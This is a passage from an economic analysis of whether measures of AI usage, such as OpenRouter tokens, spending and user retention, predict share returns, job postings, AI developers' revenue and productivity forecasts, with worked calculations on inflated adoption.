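Core accounts were at least 13 weeks old, had been active in at least eight weeks, including two of the last eight, and had spent at least $10. New accounts were less than four weeks old. Seasoned accounts met a similar experience standard but had no spending minimum. Borri and colleagues conclude that experienced, intensive use is more closely tied to later returns than casual use.

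The ranking fits the idea that lasting use is more informative, but the differences are imprecisely estimated. The table implies standard errors of about 26 basis points for core accounts and 24 for new ones. The 26-point difference between the two groups would therefore be statistically significant only if the two strategies' weekly returns had a correlation above about 0.86. For seasoned and other accounts, the correlation would have to be about 0.9. The strategies may well be that closely correlated, since they trade many of the same shares, but the published results don't include the correlation.

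The comparison with new accounts also matters less to a forecaster than the comparison with the headline index, which covers everyone. The headline index produced a larger gap in returns than either seasoned or core accounts did. On this evidence, an analyst would have gained nothing by removing inexperienced users from the index.

Weighting by money does no better. Of the three single measures, dollars produced the smallest gap and the only one that wasn't significant. The difference between dollars and tokens is well within the margin of error, so this is only weak evidence against weighting by money. All the records come from paid requests, so the test also can't show whether excluding free use would help.

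A small gap could be due to noise in the index. Borri and colleagues use AI growth to rank companies, so random jumps in the index make the rankings less accurate. If a few large customers caused most of the fluctuations in spending, dollar spending could do badly in this test and still predict revenue well.

The test also uses information that an investor in 2024 did not yet have, because the weights that combine tokens, dollars and users come from the full period. This probably matters little, because giving the three measures equal weight produces a similar gap of 58.5 basis points.

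### Why share returns are not economic output

Share prices move when investors revise their expectations of future profits. If investors became steadily more optimistic about AI between 2024 and 2026, companies exposed to it would have earned high returns even if the optimism later proved mistaken. Some of the return gap between exposed and unexposed companies appears to come from such revisions. Exposed companies beat unexposed ones by 1.7% in the days after leading developers released major models. When Borri and colleagues excluded the release weeks, the gap fell from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points.

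The gap is also a difference between two groups of companies, so it could be the same size whether one group gained while the other stood still or both fell by different amounts. If one retailer used AI to take customers from another, the gap would widen without adding to national output.

Exposure doesn't identify the companies that use AI most, either. AppLovin, which sells advertising software, has the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and Moderna, a vaccine maker, has the lowest. The average exposure of technology companies is close to zero, and AMD, a chip designer, has one of the most negative exposures. The result may also be specific to one market and period. In China, the gap was slightly negative and not statistically significant, even when Borri and colleagues used an index of Chinese AI use.

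### AI agents and job postings

Job advertisements are closer to an economic outcome than share prices are. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) matched 34.8 million US job postings to 1,784 listed companies to see whether companies more exposed to AI agents went on to advertise fewer jobs. They again measured exposure by how closely a company's shares moved with AI use, but this time counted only the tokens in requests where a model called an external tool.

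A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. These estimates control for industry, size and recent performance. The average company in the sample posts 334 jobs a month, so 2.11% is about seven jobs a month.

If a company's business was weakening for reasons unrelated to AI, investors might expect less of it, and its shares and hiring might both fall, which could create a misleading relationship. The researchers therefore also studied a single event, Anthropic's release of its coding agent Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens had been steady at just over 8% that summer and reached 21.5% by December.

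The study fixed each company's exposure just before the release and compared growth in job postings before and after. Before the release, growth did not differ significantly between exposed and unexposed companies. Afterwards, it was lower at exposed companies in every month. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 4.73% lower growth in postings over six months. The decline in growth was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and the estimate for senior jobs was not significant.

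The lack of an earlier difference makes the result more credible, but another event that autumn could have affected the same companies. The study also compares companies with one another, so it can't show how total hiring changed. If people who would have joined exposed companies found work elsewhere, the national effect would be smaller. A job posting is only an intention to hire, and postings could fall at a company whose output per worker is rising or at one that is failing. The researchers found no fall in advertised wages.

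They also tested the broader AI index from the share-return study. Exposure to this index had no significant relationship with postings once they accounted for exposure to agents. But companies with one standard deviation more exposure to the broad index increased their capital spending by about 9% more, while exposure to agents made no significant difference to investment.

The most useful measure therefore depends on the outcome, and the best measure in either study would have been the wrong choice for the other. Agent tokens helped to explain job postings but were almost useless for share returns, where Borri and colleagues found a gap of only 2.4 basis points. Both studies cover only paid requests, so separating use by type may matter as much as separating paying users from free ones.

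This study comes closest to testing AI use against a later economic outcome, but it isn't a complete forecasting test. The researchers estimated relationships across the whole period and did not report whether adding agent exposure improved predictions of held-out postings.

### No direct test of retention against spending

No published study appears to have compared how well cohort retention, spend-weighted use and headline counts predict AI companies' later revenue. The closest is the share-return study, but it examines share returns rather than revenue. It also defines core accounts by both experience and spending, so we can't tell from its results which of the two matters.

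The two OpenRouter studies contain some indirect evidence for giving expensive use more weight. In both, use of closed models was a better predictor than use of open-weight ones. The gap in share returns was 51.6 basis points for closed models and 23.0 for open-weight ones, and use by agents running on open-weight models did little to predict job postings. Closed models cost several times more per token, so weighting by dollars would give them more influence. Yet dollars did worst among the single measures, so closed models may have been informative for a reason other than price, such as their ability to do harder work.

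OpenAI's weekly users and the share who pay both rose over the year before its revenue stalled in the autumn, so both were misleadingly hopeful signs. But one company over two months can't settle which measures predict revenue, and OpenAI doesn't publish the retention figures needed for a comparison.

OpenRouter could use its existing data to test which measure best predicts customers' spending on a developer's models in the next quarter. For each model developer, it could compare growth in tokens, growth in spending and the twelve-week retention of new customers. Five large developers over eleven quarters would provide about 45 observations after allowing for the benchmark. The same events would affect many of them, so the results would be uncertain, but the test would measure spending, which is the outcome of interest.

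### How inflated adoption enters a productivity forecast

The simplest productivity forecasts use this formula:

gain = share of workers using AI × share of their hours affected × time saved in those hours

Suppose 40% of workers use AI, it affects 10% of their hours, and it saves a quarter of the time in those hours. The gain is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 1.0% of all working time. If only 25% of all workers would keep using AI without temporary discounts and workplace targets, the lasting gain is 0.625%, and the 1.0% figure overstates it by 60%.

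That correction assumes temporary and lasting users are alike, which is unlikely. People who use AI only to satisfy a target may use it for fewer hours. If AI affects 4% of these temporary users' time, it must affect 13.6% of lasting users' time for the average to be 10%. The lasting gain is 0.25 × 0.136 × 0.25, or 0.85%. Removing three-eighths of the users lowers the estimate by only 15%, because most of the benefit came from the lasting users.

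The error can also be larger than the simple formula implies. If the 25% saving comes from an experiment with willing users, and people who use AI to meet a target save no time, then even this year's gain is only 0.63% and the headline estimate was too high from the start.

Inflated adoption affects growth rates only if the inflated share changes. In the table, headline adoption rises from 20% to 40%, and the last column shows how much this adds to productivity under the original assumptions about hours and savings.

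| | Last year | This year | Growth in adoption | Added to productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline adoption | 20% | 40% | 100% | 0.50 points |
| Lasting adoption, if the inflated share stays at 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 100% | 0.31 points |
| Lasting adoption, if the inflated share rises from 10% to 37.5% | 18% | 25% | 39% | 0.18 points |

If a constant share of measured adoption is inflated, the measured growth rate is correct but the level is too high. The estimated productivity gain is also too high, because it depends on the percentage-point rise in adoption, not its growth rate. If the inflated share rises over time, the measured growth rate is too high as well.

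The distortion reverses when incentives end. Suppose that next year the inflated share of headline adoption falls to 10% while lasting adoption rises from 25% to 30%. Headline adoption would fall from 40% to about 33%, and a forecaster could conclude that workers were abandoning AI even though lasting adoption had grown by a fifth.

Projecting adoption along an S-shaped curve can make the initial error matter less. In such curves, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters often grows at a steady rate. That ratio is 2 to 3 for the headline figure of 40% adoption and 1 to 3 for the lasting figure of 25%. If it doubles every year, the headline forecast stays one year ahead of the lasting one. After three years, the two forecasts are 84% and 73%, and the overstatement has shrunk from 60% to 16%.

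This depends on everyone eventually adopting AI. If people who stop using it when an incentive ends never return, the adoption curve should level off below 100%, and forecasts that ignore this would still be too high decades later.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applies similar reasoning to tasks instead of workers. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of US work and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4% gave a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. The savings estimate came from experiments with models now several generations old, so the forecast is mainly useful today as an example of the method.

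The 23% represents adoption in that calculation. Replacing it with 40% would raise the forecast to 1.15%, while 25% would give 0.72%. Inserting a survey's adoption rate directly would be a mistake, though, because a worker who uses AI once a week has not handed over 40% of the tasks that AI could do.

A later forecast by OECD economists, *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025), treats adoption as a separate assumption and varies it between scenarios. For countries with high exposure and adoption, such as the United States, it projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over ten years. If lasting adoption were five-eighths of the assumed rate, as in the example of 25% and 40%, and the gains fell in proportion, the range would be about 0.25 to 0.8 points. At the top of the range, AI would then raise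 output per hour by about 8% after a decade, instead of 14%.
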